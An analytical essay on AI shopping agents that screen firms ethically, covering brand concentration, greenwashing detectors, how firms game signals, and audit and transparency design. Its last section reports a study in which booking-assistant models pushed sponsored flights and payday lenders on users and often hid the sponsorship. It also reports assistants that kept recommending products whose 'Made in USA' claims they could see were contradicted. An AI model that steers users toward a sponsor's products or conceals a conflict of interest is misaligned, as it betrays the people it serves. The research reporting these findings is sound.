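For *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to name up to five brands for a given type of product, without searching the web. For cordless drills, all 240 lists contained the same five brands. L.L.Bean never appeared among the hiking jackets, and neither Braun nor Philips appeared among the coffee makers. L.L.Bean appeared in 5.4% of the lists when the researchers described a shopper's needs in detail,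 and in 88.5% when they borrowed language from the brand's own marketing. The models had information about the brand that ordinary requests rarely brought up, and an ethical filter can't help a well-behaved firm that never reaches the shortlist.

A less formal test had a similar result. For *Why do all the new shopping bots recommend the same gift*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg reporters asked several assistants what to buy their mother for Christmas. ChatGPT and Walmart's Sparky both suggested a bathrobe, while Perplexity suggested a photo frame. Amazon's Rufus avoided the generic answer by first asking about her interests.

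Models differ more when they choose from a fixed list. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Search Engine Journal's test, the three Claude models did not all share a favourite in any of the six product types. For coffee, Haiku and Sonnet favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, calling it the "safest crowd-pleaser". But each model was fairly consistent, choosing its favourite between 67% and 94% of the time on average. If most shoppers gave the same brief request to the same model, one coffee could get most of the sales.

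An update to a widely used model can shift sales across a whole market at once. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most often chosen office lamp and toilet paper in Allouah and colleagues' shop changed, and a Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products on offer were the same. An honest roaster could lose its customers in the same way without changing anything it does.

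A provider might try to prevent this by telling its agents to spread their purchases among several fair roasters. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would work well. In its experiments, 16 models answered open questions, such as naming a city, and each was rewarded for giving a different answer from another copy of itself. The copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. Different models matched each other less often than copies did. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the shippers' choices. AI shippers crowded onto one carrier on the first day, but the market's rules determined whether the crowding lasted.

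Agents may also focus on different parts of a firm's record. Semafor cites a finding by BrightEdge, a search-optimization company, that Google's AI Overviews are 44% more likely than ChatGPT to portray a brand negatively. Google's criticism tends to be about lawsuits, recalls and news, while ChatGPT's tends to be about product reviews and costs. A roaster whose growers have sued it might therefore have more trouble with Google.

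None of these tests gave the agents an ethical instruction, and it is unclear whether doing so would make them behave more alike. Telling Cherep and colleagues' agents that the user valued experts led them all to favour endorsed products, but the AI travel agents responded very unevenly to a shared ethical instruction.

### Whose values the filter applies

A provider that sets one filter for everyone has to decide questions its users disagree on, such as whether workers, animals or the environment matter most. A default that considers only workers' pay would allow eggs from caged hens, and a user who assumes the agent "shops ethically" might never find out. Many users would object to a filter that excluded firms for their politics, though few would mind if it excluded those that use forced labour.

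When many agents share a default filter, it can have the effect of a boycott without anyone organizing one. Organizers of an ordinary boycott have to persuade people to avoid a firm, and most people won't bother. But if agents choose 40% of all the coffee people buy, and 90% of users keep the default filter, a roaster that fails it could lose 36% of its sales, even if hardly any of those customers know about the exclusion or would agree with it.

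A boycott of that size could do a lot of good. A roaster that underpays its growers might ignore losing 1% of its customers, but not 36%. But a mistaken exclusion would do just as much damage, and the firm might not know how to end it. Boycott organizers usually say what they want, whereas an agent may drop a firm without telling anyone why.

The default would also attract outside pressure. Campaigners, industry groups, governments and competitors with an invented scandal would have to persuade only one company instead of millions of shoppers. A provider that is also a retailer might have its own reasons for wanting some firms to fail.

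### What a common standard makes easier

A common standard can give firms a stronger reason to improve. Suppose ten filters each require a different improvement, each improvement costs 30, and passing each filter is worth 10. No firm would make any of these improvements. If all ten filters required the same improvement, it would be worth 100 and still cost 30. But as in the gaming example, when agents rely on the same evidence of good conduct, faking that evidence also becomes more rewarding. In principle, agents could share a definition of fair pay and still look for evidence of it in different places.

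Energy Star shows the value of a clear target, since refrigerator makers knew its requirement in advance. They might have improved efficiency much less if ten labels had each measured it differently.

A single standard is also cheaper to comply with. If each filter required its own paperwork at $3,000 a year, ten filters would cost a roaster $30,000. A multinational could easily pay that, but a small roaster might give up on most of the filters and lose those sales, even if it pays its growers well. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. By analogy, a shared filter reduces the advantage of firms that can afford to comply with many filters.

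Agent providers could also share the cost of checking. Suppose a proper investigation of a roaster, including visits to farms, costs $5,000, and each of ten providers would pay at most $1,000 for the result. None would investigate alone, but together they could split the cost at $500 each.

Finally, a shared filter's mistakes may be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to detect when results follow directly from one algorithm's ranking than when they emerge from many algorithms. If a shared filter rejected most roasters that publish only in Spanish, researchers could find this by testing one system, and one correction would restore those roasters' sales everywhere.

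## How could an agent tell a gamed signal from an honest one?

An agent can examine the wording of a claim, compare it with the rest of the product page, look for outside records, or trace a certificate back to its issuer. Checking the wording takes the least effort and is the easiest check to defeat, because the firm chooses the words. A firm has less control over court records or a certifier's register, but often nobody keeps a record of the conduct the user cares about.

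### Concrete actions and vague promises

Braun and colleagues trained language models to sort claims in sustainability reports as implemented, planned or indeterminate, and to identify each claim's topic, such as emissions or waste. A roaster's statement that "we paid growers $3.40 a pound last year" would count as implemented, and "we will pay growers fairly by 2030" as planned. "We care about growers" would count as indeterminate because it commits the roaster to nothing.

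The researchers measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). A low value of either pulls F1 down. The best model averaged 67.6 out of 100 on topics it had seen in training, but 49.0 on topics the researchers had held back. Five larger models trained with the same method scored between 33 and 41 on the held-back topics. Four of the five scored slightly lower there than with simpler training, although the paper describes the results as no worse.

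Firms could exploit this weakness. Braun and colleagues note that a company can change what it reports on, or its phrasing, without changing what it does. If a detector had learned mostly from claims about emissions, a roaster could be vague about soil health instead. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle unfamiliar topics better.

*DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on a simpler task. Its system used the AI model DeepSeek-V3.1 to analyze 9,369 annual reports from Chinese listed companies. The model first picked out environmental terms, then judged whether each one, in context, described a real improvement or was only symbolic. When the model could look up background information, its F1 on the second step was about 90%. Giving it more of the surrounding text instead made almost no difference. The correct answers came from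 students with a background in finance, and nobody checked whether the companies had made the improvements, so the score measures only agreement with the students' reading.

Xu and colleagues identified greenwashing by comparing a company's wording with its environmental rating from an outside agency. They flagged a company if its share of substantive terms was above the industry average but its rating was below average, so the flagged companies were ones whose reports sounded relatively concrete. These companies received more environmental penalties, but their low ratings could explain much of that, since a heavy polluter is more likely to be fined whatever it writes.

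A firm that knows agents prefer concrete claims can supply them. "We paid $3.40 a pound" is just as concrete when it is false.

Wording can also make an honest firm look guilty. Calamai and colleagues describe a system that scored tweets on linguistic cues and gave a high greenwashing score to one that merely invited people to read about a company's low-carbon commitment. They also review a study in which companies that had broken environmental rules published longer, more positive and less readable reports than companies with clean records. An agent could look more closely at reports with those features, but a guilty firm can easily shorten its report and tone it down.

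### When a listing contradicts itself

An agent can notice that two parts of a product page disagree without using outside information. Meyer and Harris (2026), in *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, tested this at Columbia Law School with Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They looked for products that had "Made in USA" in the title or listing but gave their country of origin as somewhere else, or just "imported". They found that both companies can technically detect such conflicts, which appear to be common on both sites. Yet the assistants kept recommending or displaying the products, according to News 12's *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle 'Made in USA' claims*.

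In the queries Baratta (2026) describes in The American Prospect, Alexa's answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked for products "Made in the USA", Alexa said it didn't have access to that information. When the phrase was left out, it offered many products but not the American-made ones. It found those when the query used "in USA". PPC Land reports that the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern, and that Alexa readily listed products made in China.

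The researchers also asked the chatbots why their companies didn't act on the conflicts. Both described the inaction as a business decision. According to Digital Trends, Alexa replied that the harm to American brands was real but easier to ignore until it cost Amazon something.

These answers are weak evidence about the companies' motives. A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without access to the decisions it is explaining, and a leading question can shape the answer. When the Journal asked Sparky about a similar refusal, Sparky gave a more innocent explanation, that it had been "overly cautious". Amazon denies intentionally withholding information about origin and says it is working to make Alexa's answers more accurate.

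The different treatment of American and Chinese products is better evidence because other people can repeat the test, but it still doesn't show why the treatment differs. Amazon may be protecting its overseas sellers, as Alexa's answers suggested. It may also have been wary of the phrase "Made in USA", which US rules reserve for products that are all or virtually all made there.

If two statements of a product's origin contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which, and the seller may have made an honest mistake. Amazon says it gets origin information from manufacturers and third-party sellers, so the same party may well have written both statements. A dishonest seller can avoid a contradiction by entering "USA" in both places, so this check catches careless sellers more reliably than dishonest ones.

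An agent could also test whether a claim is plausible. Coffee loses roughly a sixth of its weight in roasting, so a pound of roasted coffee takes about 1.2 pounds of raw beans. If a roaster claims to pay $3.40 a pound for raw beans, it would spend about $4.08 on beans for each pound of coffee it sells. If it sells that coffee for $5 a pound, only 92 cents is left for shipping, roasting, packaging and the shop's share, and the agent would have good reason to doubt the claim. But a dishonest roaster could pass this test by charging more, which would also increase its profit on each bag.

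Comparing a firm's figures from one year to the next can mislead an agent. Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models*, extracted 2.9 million data points from the reports of 600 large European companies between 2014 and 2023. The companies' reported emissions from suppliers and customers rose sharply, largely because disclosure had improved. An agent that read the increase as worse conduct would penalise companies for disclosing more.

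### Checking a claim against a store of facts

An agent can also collect facts about a company beforehand and check each new claim against them. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) builds a knowledge graph from facts in 37 company reports, a network that links each company to its factories, targets and yearly figures. The graph keeps targets separate from results, so the system can tell a plan to cut emissions by 30% from an actual cut.

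To check a claim, the system finds the company in the graph and looks for facts up to three links away that resemble the claim. A language model then labels the claim as greenwashing, not greenwashing, or impossible to judge on the evidence. A second version searches passages from the reports instead of the graph, and a third chooses whichever of the first two gives the better justification.

Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing, but Kaoukis and colleagues used a small collection that comes close. It has 91 claims drawn from news stories and regulators' records, but they could use only 51 because they lacked matching reports for the rest. With a few examples in its prompt but no facts to consult, the model judged 16 of the 51 claims and got all 16 right. The combined version judged 39 and got 36 right. The facts mainly helped the model judge many more claims, though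 it made three mistakes.

The researchers also tested 620 claims that a language model had written and labelled from news articles. The combined version gave a verdict on 75% of them and was right on 84% of those, or 63% of the whole set. A system that passed every claim would have been right on 64%, because that many were labelled "not greenwashing", but it would have caught no greenwashing. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a detector is.

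EmeraldMind can catch a company whose advertising contradicts its own report, but not one that puts the same false figure in both, because all the facts in its graph come from the companies themselves. The researchers leave adding regulatory data to future work. The method would also help little with the typical small roaster, which publishes no sustainability report. The agent would then have to decide whether "can't judge" means the coffee passes or fails.

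### Records from inspectors, courts and satellites

A firm has much less control over records that other people keep. Ali Enterprises, the garment factory in Karachi, had registered only a fraction of its workers for social security. An agent that compared the number of registered workers with the volume of clothing the factory exported might have flagged the factory as suspicious.

A clean record is harder to interpret. Suppose labour inspectors visit a randomly chosen tenth of all farms each year and always detect underpayment. A farm that underpays its workers every year still has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of a clean five-year record. The agent therefore needs to know whether anyone has inspected the farm, which a list of violations doesn't show. A firm can also keep violations off its own record by hiring workers through a contractor, or by closing a company with a bad record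 and opening another. To connect the businesses involved, the agent would need reliable ownership information.

Inspection data can sometimes reveal a dishonest inspector. In Gujarat, the colleges found 19% of boiler chimney readings just below the legal limit, while the auditors reported far more in that range. Suppose an auditor submits ten readings and at least seven are in that range. If each honest reading independently had a 19% chance of falling there, this would happen by luck about once in 1,600 times. An agent that could see all of an auditor's reports could spot the pattern, even though each report looks fine by itself. But an auditor who expected this check could invent numbers that were more spread out.

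Satellite images can provide evidence without anyone's cooperation, as long as the harm is visible from above. They can show whether a farmer cleared forest to plant coffee, but not what the farmer earned for the crop. To use the images, an agent has to know where the coffee grew. The EU's deforestation regulation, which the EU has postponed more than once, requires importers to give the authorities the coordinates of the land. A shopping agent could use those coordinates only if the roaster also published them.

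A dishonest roaster could publish the coordinates of a farm that cleared no forest and buy most of its beans elsewhere. The agent could partly guard against this by comparing the farm's area with the roaster's sales. If farms in the region produce about a tonne per hectare, a ten-hectare farm can't supply 60 tonnes. The roaster would then have to list more farms. Unless the agent could check with the farmers, the roaster could include some that sell it nothing.

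### Proving who issued a certificate

An agent can catch a copied or altered certificate by looking it up in the certifier's public register, if there is one. A digital signature lets the agent check much of the record without a lookup. The certifier has two linked keys (very long numbers), one secret and one public. When it issues a certificate, it uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the record's exact contents. The agent uses the public key to test whether the signature and the contents match. If the roaster changes the expiry date, the test fails, and the roaster can't calculate a new signature without the secret key.

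A valid signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. An auditor who never visited the factory can sign a false certificate, and a roaster can sign its "Grower Promise" with its own key. So the agent still needs a list of issuers it has reason to trust. It also has to check whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate since signing it, which again requires a lookup.

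Even with a signature, the roaster that buys 6% of its beans from a certified cooperative can still use the genuine certificate for all its coffee. If the certifier also recorded every sale, an agent could see that the roaster had bought enough certified beans for only 6,000 of its 100,000 bags.

Recording sales also helps catch overclaiming that no single record reveals. If a cooperative harvests 100 tonnes and five roasters each claim to have bought 40, each claim is possible by itself, but together they add up to twice the harvest. A register that subtracted each sale from the harvest would reject the third roaster's full claim, since only 20 tonnes would be left. This works only if the harvest figure is right. If the cooperative reported 200 tonnes, it could buy uncertified beans from its neighbours and sell them as its own.

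### Digital product passports

The European Union plans to require digital product passports for many goods. These are electronic records that buyers and authorities can open by scanning a code on the product. They could give agents facts in a standard format, with a company legally responsible for those facts.

The EU's 2023 batteries regulation introduces the first mandatory passports, which are required from February 18, 2027, for batteries in electric cars, e-bikes and scooters, and for larger industrial batteries. These passports include the battery's carbon footprint and the company's account of how it sources raw materials responsibly. A broader 2024 regulation allows the EU to require passports for most other physical products, one group at a time. It gave the European Commission until July 19, 2026, to set up a central registry. In its 2025 work plan, the Commission scheduled the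 clothing rules for 2027. Companies normally get at least 18 months to comply, so shoppers are unlikely to see mandatory passports on jackets before late 2028.

The 2024 regulation doesn't apply to food, so the roaster won't need a passport for its coffee. It also focuses on environmental qualities such as durability and recycled content. If a user wants a jacket from a factory with safe working conditions, the passport may list what the fabric is made of but include little about the factory.

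The company that puts the product on the market is responsible for the information in its passport. Customs officers can check that an imported product is in the registry, but they can't tell from this whether a claim of 40% recycled content is true. A determined firm could still enter a false figure or attach the code for one batch of goods to another. The law gives firms more reason not to, because the authorities can demand evidence and a false entry leaves a lasting record in the company's name.

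### How many misleading claims get through

Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims, of which 300 are misleading. Its detector catches 80% of the misleading claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, so it rejects 240 misleading claims and 70 honest ones. Of the 690 claims that pass, 60 are misleading. The check has cut the share of misleading claims from 30% to about 9%, but almost a quarter of the claims it rejected were honest.

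Then firms learn what the detector looks for, and it catches only 40% of the misleading claims. Most of the benefit disappears, because 180 of the 810 claims that pass (22%) are now misleading. The agent still rejects the same 70 honest claims, which now make up 37% of all its rejections.

The table adds two cases in which the detector works as well as in the first, but misleading claims are more common in one and less common in the other.

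| Misleading claims per 1,000 | Share the detector catches | Misleading claims among those that pass | Honest claims among those it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 60 of 690 (9%) | 70 of 310 (23%) |
| 300 | 40% | 180 of 810 (22%) | 70 of 190 (37%) |
| 50 | 80% | 10 of 865 (1%) | 95 of 135 (70%) |
| 570 | 80% | 114 of 501 (23%) | 43 of 499 (9%) |

When misleading claims are rare, most of the claims an agent rejects can be honest. This makes published scores hard to apply, because researchers often test detectors on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Calamai and colleagues calculate that a detector's F1 score of 90% on such a set would drop to 47% if only 5% of the texts were positive. For example, the detector might find 45 of 50 misleading texts but also flag 95 of 950 honest ones, so only 45 of its 140 warnings would be right.

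Nobody knows what share of claims are misleading. The 57% that Australia's consumer regulator found is a share of businesses, not of claims. An international check in 2020, which Calamai and colleagues also cite, found misleading green claims on 40% of around 500 business websites. A website with one misleading claim and 19 honest ones would count as misleading, so the share of misleading claims could be much lower.

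The drop from 80% to 40% is also invented, but some drop seems likely because the companies in these studies wrote their reports before the detectors existed and had no chance to adapt. Calamai and colleagues warn that changing individual words can fool models trained for a specific task. Outside records, such as court judgments, should hold up better because a firm can't rewrite them as easily as its own website.

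The 9% in the first example would also understate the risk if the agent ranked the claims that passed and chose the most impressive. Gamed claims might rank first more often because businesses write them to impress. If each misleading claim were twice as likely as an honest one to rank first, the agent's top choice would be misleading 16% of the time.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose the agent looks up the 690 remaining claims in an outside register, which contradicts half of the 60 misleading ones and, wrongly, 2% of the 630 honest ones. If the agent rejects the contradicted claims, about 647 remain, of which 30, or just under 5%, are misleading. Asking another language model to read the same product page would probably help less, since whatever misled the first model could easily mislead the second.

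### Doubts that don't change the purchase

An agent that detects a misleading claim helps the user only if it acts on what it found. In November 2026, a writer for Search Engine Journal had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop for Christmas presents 6,156 times. Each model could search ten invented listings, ask the user a question, and buy. On just over half of the trips, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the others'. The fake scented candle, for instance, cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40.

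The models bought the fake on 37% of the trips where it was available. They wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake anyway in 137 of those cases (43%). Claude Sonnet wrote that the price of an air fryer "could be a trap", then bought it because nothing else in the data pointed to one. The 315 cases included only ten questions to the user, all about the size of the slippers.

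The 43% shows that writing down a doubt didn't guarantee caution. It doesn't show that doubts made a bad purchase more likely, because the writer couldn't count the doubts of models that hide their reasoning, and the models that show it may have favored the fake for other reasons. Similarly, the assistants in the Columbia study recognized a false "Made in USA" claim and kept recommending the product. The models in Liu and Liu's experiment could report a company's legal settlement when asked about it but barely took it into account in their investment advice.

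The models bought the fake on 19% of trips when the user stated no preference, but on 40% when the user wanted the very best and 53% when the user wanted the best value. An agent might therefore check less carefully when a user asks for "the best-value fair-trade coffee" than when a user asks only for fair-trade coffee, though the test included no ethical requests.

Suppose the agent in the first example flags the same claims as before but rejects only 57% of them, which is roughly how often the shopping models avoided the fake after writing that a deal looked suspicious. It would then reject about 45% of the misleading claims instead of 80%, and about 20% of the claims that passed would be misleading instead of 9%. Failing to act on some of its flags would weaken the filter almost as much as firms' adaptation did.

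The test used invented products, and the writer ran the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may have extra checks. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku bought the fake 60% of the time, while Claude Opus never bought it in 360 shopping trips. Some models can avoid an obvious fake, but a $6 candle with 39,000 perfect reviews is much easier to doubt than a genuine certificate that covers only 6% of a roaster's beans.

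## How could a filter be designed so that gaming it pays less?

Better detection changes firms' behavior only if it affects their profits. In the earlier example, passing the filter is worth $100,000 to a firm, which keeps $20,000 of that if it improves its conduct and $80,000 if it games the filter. The agent provider has to close that $60,000 gap, either by catching more of the firms that game the filter or by making the ones it catches lose more.

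### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

Suppose the provider detects gaming with probability *p*. A firm that it catches forfeits the 100 (all amounts here are in thousands of dollars) and also suffers a penalty *P*. Gaming then leaves the firm with 80 − *p*(100 + *P*) on average, while improving leaves it with 20. Gaming stops being the better choice when

*p*(100 + *P*) > 60

*p* must be above 0.6 with no penalty, but only above 0.2 with a penalty of 200. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* derives a condition of the same form, in which only the product of the two numbers affects the firm's choice.

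A firm that would have to spend 120 to improve would give up instead. The product has to exceed 80 to deter it from gaming, and the growers gain nothing.

A provider can't fine a roaster but can exclude it for longer. A ban costs the firm only what it would otherwise have earned honestly, which is 20 a year in the example, so a penalty of 200 would take a ten-year ban. A firm with an unknown brand could also come back under another name.

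Random deep checks would let the provider raise *p* without investigating every firm. Suppose each check includes a visit to the farms and a review of the invoices, costs $5,000, catches gaming 80% of the time, and wrongly condemns 2% of the honest firms checked. The table shows what it takes to stop gaming from paying better than being honest.

| Penalty | Share of firms to check | Cost of checks per 1,000 firms | Honest firms condemned per 1,000 | Loss to each |
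|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | $3.75 million | 15 | $100,000 |
| 50 | 50% | $2.5 million | 10 | $150,000 |
| 200 | 25% | $1.25 million | 5 | $300,000 |
| 500 | 12.5% | $0.63 million | 2.5 | $600,000 |

The total loss to honest firms is the same in every row, but harsher penalties concentrate it on fewer of them. A loss of $600,000 would probably close a small roaster, though a multinational could absorb it. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a decision-maker that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the harshest penalty available and very few checks. One that counted that harm would check more and punish less. In the model, checking more than deterrence requires does no good, because only honest firms are left to accuse.

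### Graded scores and unequal weights

A pass mark makes the last point needed to pass very valuable. A firm one point short can fake it for 5 and gain 100. If each point instead brought in a little more business, worth say 4, faking one wouldn't be worthwhile, but neither would earning one through better conduct at a cost of 20. A graded score gives good firms a reason to improve beyond what a pass mark would require, but if every point is worth little, it discourages improvement as well as gaming.

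*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) nevertheless recommends that a decision-maker that wants accuracy use flatter scores, which respond less to the data than the data seem to justify, especially where they are easy to manipulate. A credit score, for example, might give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to how much of the credit limit the borrower is using now. This works only if the decision-maker is large enough to influence how people behave. A single small college can't change how applicants prepare for a test, so it does best to use the scores fully, and admissions become less accurate as a result. Agent providers with small market shares would also be tempted to use their data fully.

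A filter can discourage gaming without discouraging improvement by weighting evidence unequally. It could ignore text and count only records that cost more to forge than to earn, such as entries in a certifier's sales register. If a point costs 25 to forge and 20 to earn, as in the earlier example, a reward of 22 per point would make it worthwhile to improve but not to forge.

The drawback is that some honest roasters aren't in any register. A small roaster that pays well will still stay out if joining costs $3,000 a year and the filter brings it only $2,000 in profit.

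Checks can make up for evidence that is easy to fake. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects the lie, the applicant ends up 2 worse off than if they had got the loan. When the lender detects 5% of such lies, lying costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. When it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The lender can therefore keep asking about assets, which helps honest people who have them. A shopping agent could likewise accept a small roaster's own statement of what it pays growers, as long as someone might ask for the invoices.

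But the checks have to cover every cheap way to cheat. If the provider investigates only certificates, firms will put their effort into text. Checks are also harder to plan when firms are ranked. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold passes, but hard to find when only the top few can win. An agent's shortlist is the second kind of contest.

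### Varying the evidence

The provider could also make it impossible for firms to predict which evidence it will check. Suppose there are five kinds of evidence about growers' pay, and the filter checks one at random for each firm. Faking each kind costs 20 and adds a one-in-five chance of gaining 100, which is worth 20. The firm therefore gains nothing on average, whether it fakes one kind or all five. A firm that improves its conduct passes whichever kind is checked, and still keeps 20.

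As before, this works only if firms can't reuse one fake for several kinds of evidence. A small roaster that pays well but can document only three of the five kinds would fail 40% of the time. The provider could let it submit different evidence after a failure, but firms gaming the filter would get the same second chance.

Researchers disagree about how much randomness helps. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes work in which the most accurate rule may need to be random, but adds that using such a rule can cause legal problems. In the model of *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), giving tests in a random order never helps deter gaming.

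### Publishing the criteria or hiding them

Many organizations prefer to keep their decision rules secret. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), a study of machine learning in public bodies, people working on tax fraud worried that their model would become less useful if its weights were public. A shopping agent's provider could make the same argument about its ethical filter. Firms can eventually work out a secret rule, but the provider may change it before they do.

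Secrecy can also make a filter less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines a decision-maker that expects gaming, raises its standard to compensate, and keeps the rule secret. The study used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who had to guess the rule from other people's results. When applicants had seen only a few results, the secret rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the same rule made public. The gap was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results.

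With little information, roughly half of the deserving applicants failed under the secret rule but would have passed if they had known it. An honest roaster in the coffee example could fail in the same way, because a roaster at the old standard needs 19 extra points of signals once the provider raises the pass mark. A large company can pay a consultant to find this out, but a small one may never learn why its sales fell.

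The experiment compares publishing a rule with keeping the same rule secret, and that rule was designed for people who know it. A provider that correctly predicted what firms would guess about the rule could design a better secret one. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to publish a filter's criteria. In its model, an employer looks at one feature that makes workers more productive and another that only tends to accompany talent. If the employer reveals the second feature, everyone fakes it, and it stops being informative. Talented workers then have to invest more in the first feature to stand out. The employer can be better off as a result, even if the second feature is very easy to fake.

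Suppose an agent secretly favours roasters that name their farms, because those roasters tend to pay growers more. If the provider announces this, every roaster will name some farms, and the good ones will need to prove what they pay. In Wang and colleagues' model of an employer judging workers, whether the employer gains from such an announcement depends on how costly and how useful the productive feature is. They also assume that workers can't discover the hidden feature by themselves. When the employer gains, workers often lose because they have to spend more to stand out. Honest roasters could similarly end up spending more on paperwork instead of growers.

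Two further results concern filters that learn from their mistakes. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who can't see the current rule respond to a mixture of past ones, which raises the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker that chooses rules at random does better by revealing each choice, because this gives it more control over how people respond. That finding conflicts with the five-evidence example, which works only if the choice stays secret. The example assumes a fixed filter and covers only what a firm would gain by faking.

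*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that fear of gaming justifies much less secrecy than organizations claim. A provider might cite gaming to avoid revealing that its filter is inaccurate or favours its business partners. Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences. They also propose using error rates as a warning sign, since they argue that publishing these doesn't help anyone game the system. If the errors fall mainly on one group, the organization would have to explain why and might have to disclose more.

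A shopping agent's provider could publish what counts as fair pay, which kinds of evidence the filter accepts, and how often it wrongly rejects small roasters. An outside auditor could see the exact weights. The provider would keep secret only which firms it will check next and what it will ask them for. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* supports announcing how often checks happen, because if the frequency is hidden, checks deter firms only as much as firms expect them.

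A rejected firm should also get a reason it can act on. An honest roaster that reads "We found no record of what you pay for 94% of your beans" knows what to send. A dishonest one mainly learns which records to forge, and forging invoices is riskier than rewriting a web page.

### Remembering retractions and reporting doubt

Most web pages show only their current text, so a roaster can claim to pay all its growers $3.40 a pound, delete the claim when a journalist calls, and start again. An agent with access to old versions could count the deleted claim against the roaster, which would make false claims riskier.

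It would also make correcting them more costly. Suppose a roaster discovers that a claim on its site is wrong, and leaving it up carries a 10% chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 30. If the agent's response to a correction would cost the roaster more than 30, the roaster does better to say nothing. The agent should therefore treat a prompt, open correction much more leniently than a claim that someone else exposed. It also needs a way to clear old findings, or it could keep penalizing a small firm for an honest mistake or for a false story about the firm.

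Telling the user about doubts is gentler than excluding firms. The agent might say that a certificate covers 6% of a roaster's beans and that it found nothing about the rest. Suppose marking a claim "unverified" cuts what it brings in from 100 to 40. Gaming would then leave the firm with 20, no more than improving does, if the agent can verify the improvement. An honest roaster without paperwork would lose 60 instead of the 100 it would lose if excluded.

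But the agent has to tell users about the doubt, which the models in Search Engine Journal's test rarely did. Users also have to care about it. The note has no effect if they buy the cheapest coffee regardless, or let the agent buy without asking them.

### Who would pay for an honest filter?

These designs all assume that the provider wants an accurate filter, but the provider may earn more from a lenient one. A roaster that saves 50 cents on a $10 bag by underpaying its growers can offer the provider an extra 5% commission, which a roaster that pays its growers fairly may not be able to match.

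In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how models handle such a conflict. They had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel company. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but didn't require it. For each combination of reasoning setting and type of user, each model chose 100 times between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

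Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the user had asked to book a different airline, every model brought up the sponsored one at least sometimes. In those cases, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

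In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which an ethical filter would presumably exclude. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them. The other models tested did so more than 60% of the time, although their instructions were to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models, but they usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often. The study suggests that a short sponsorship note in the provider's instructions can outweigh a clear interest of the user, and growers' pay is harder to see than the price of a flight. But the study doesn't show that real providers use such notes, it includes no ethical filter, and newer models may behave differently.

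Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time. The original results implied about 71% for GPT-4o, and the rate was perhaps lower this time because OpenAI had updated the model. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for OpenAI's. A table works well for prices the model already has, but it would help less with growers' pay if each roaster had supplied its own entry.

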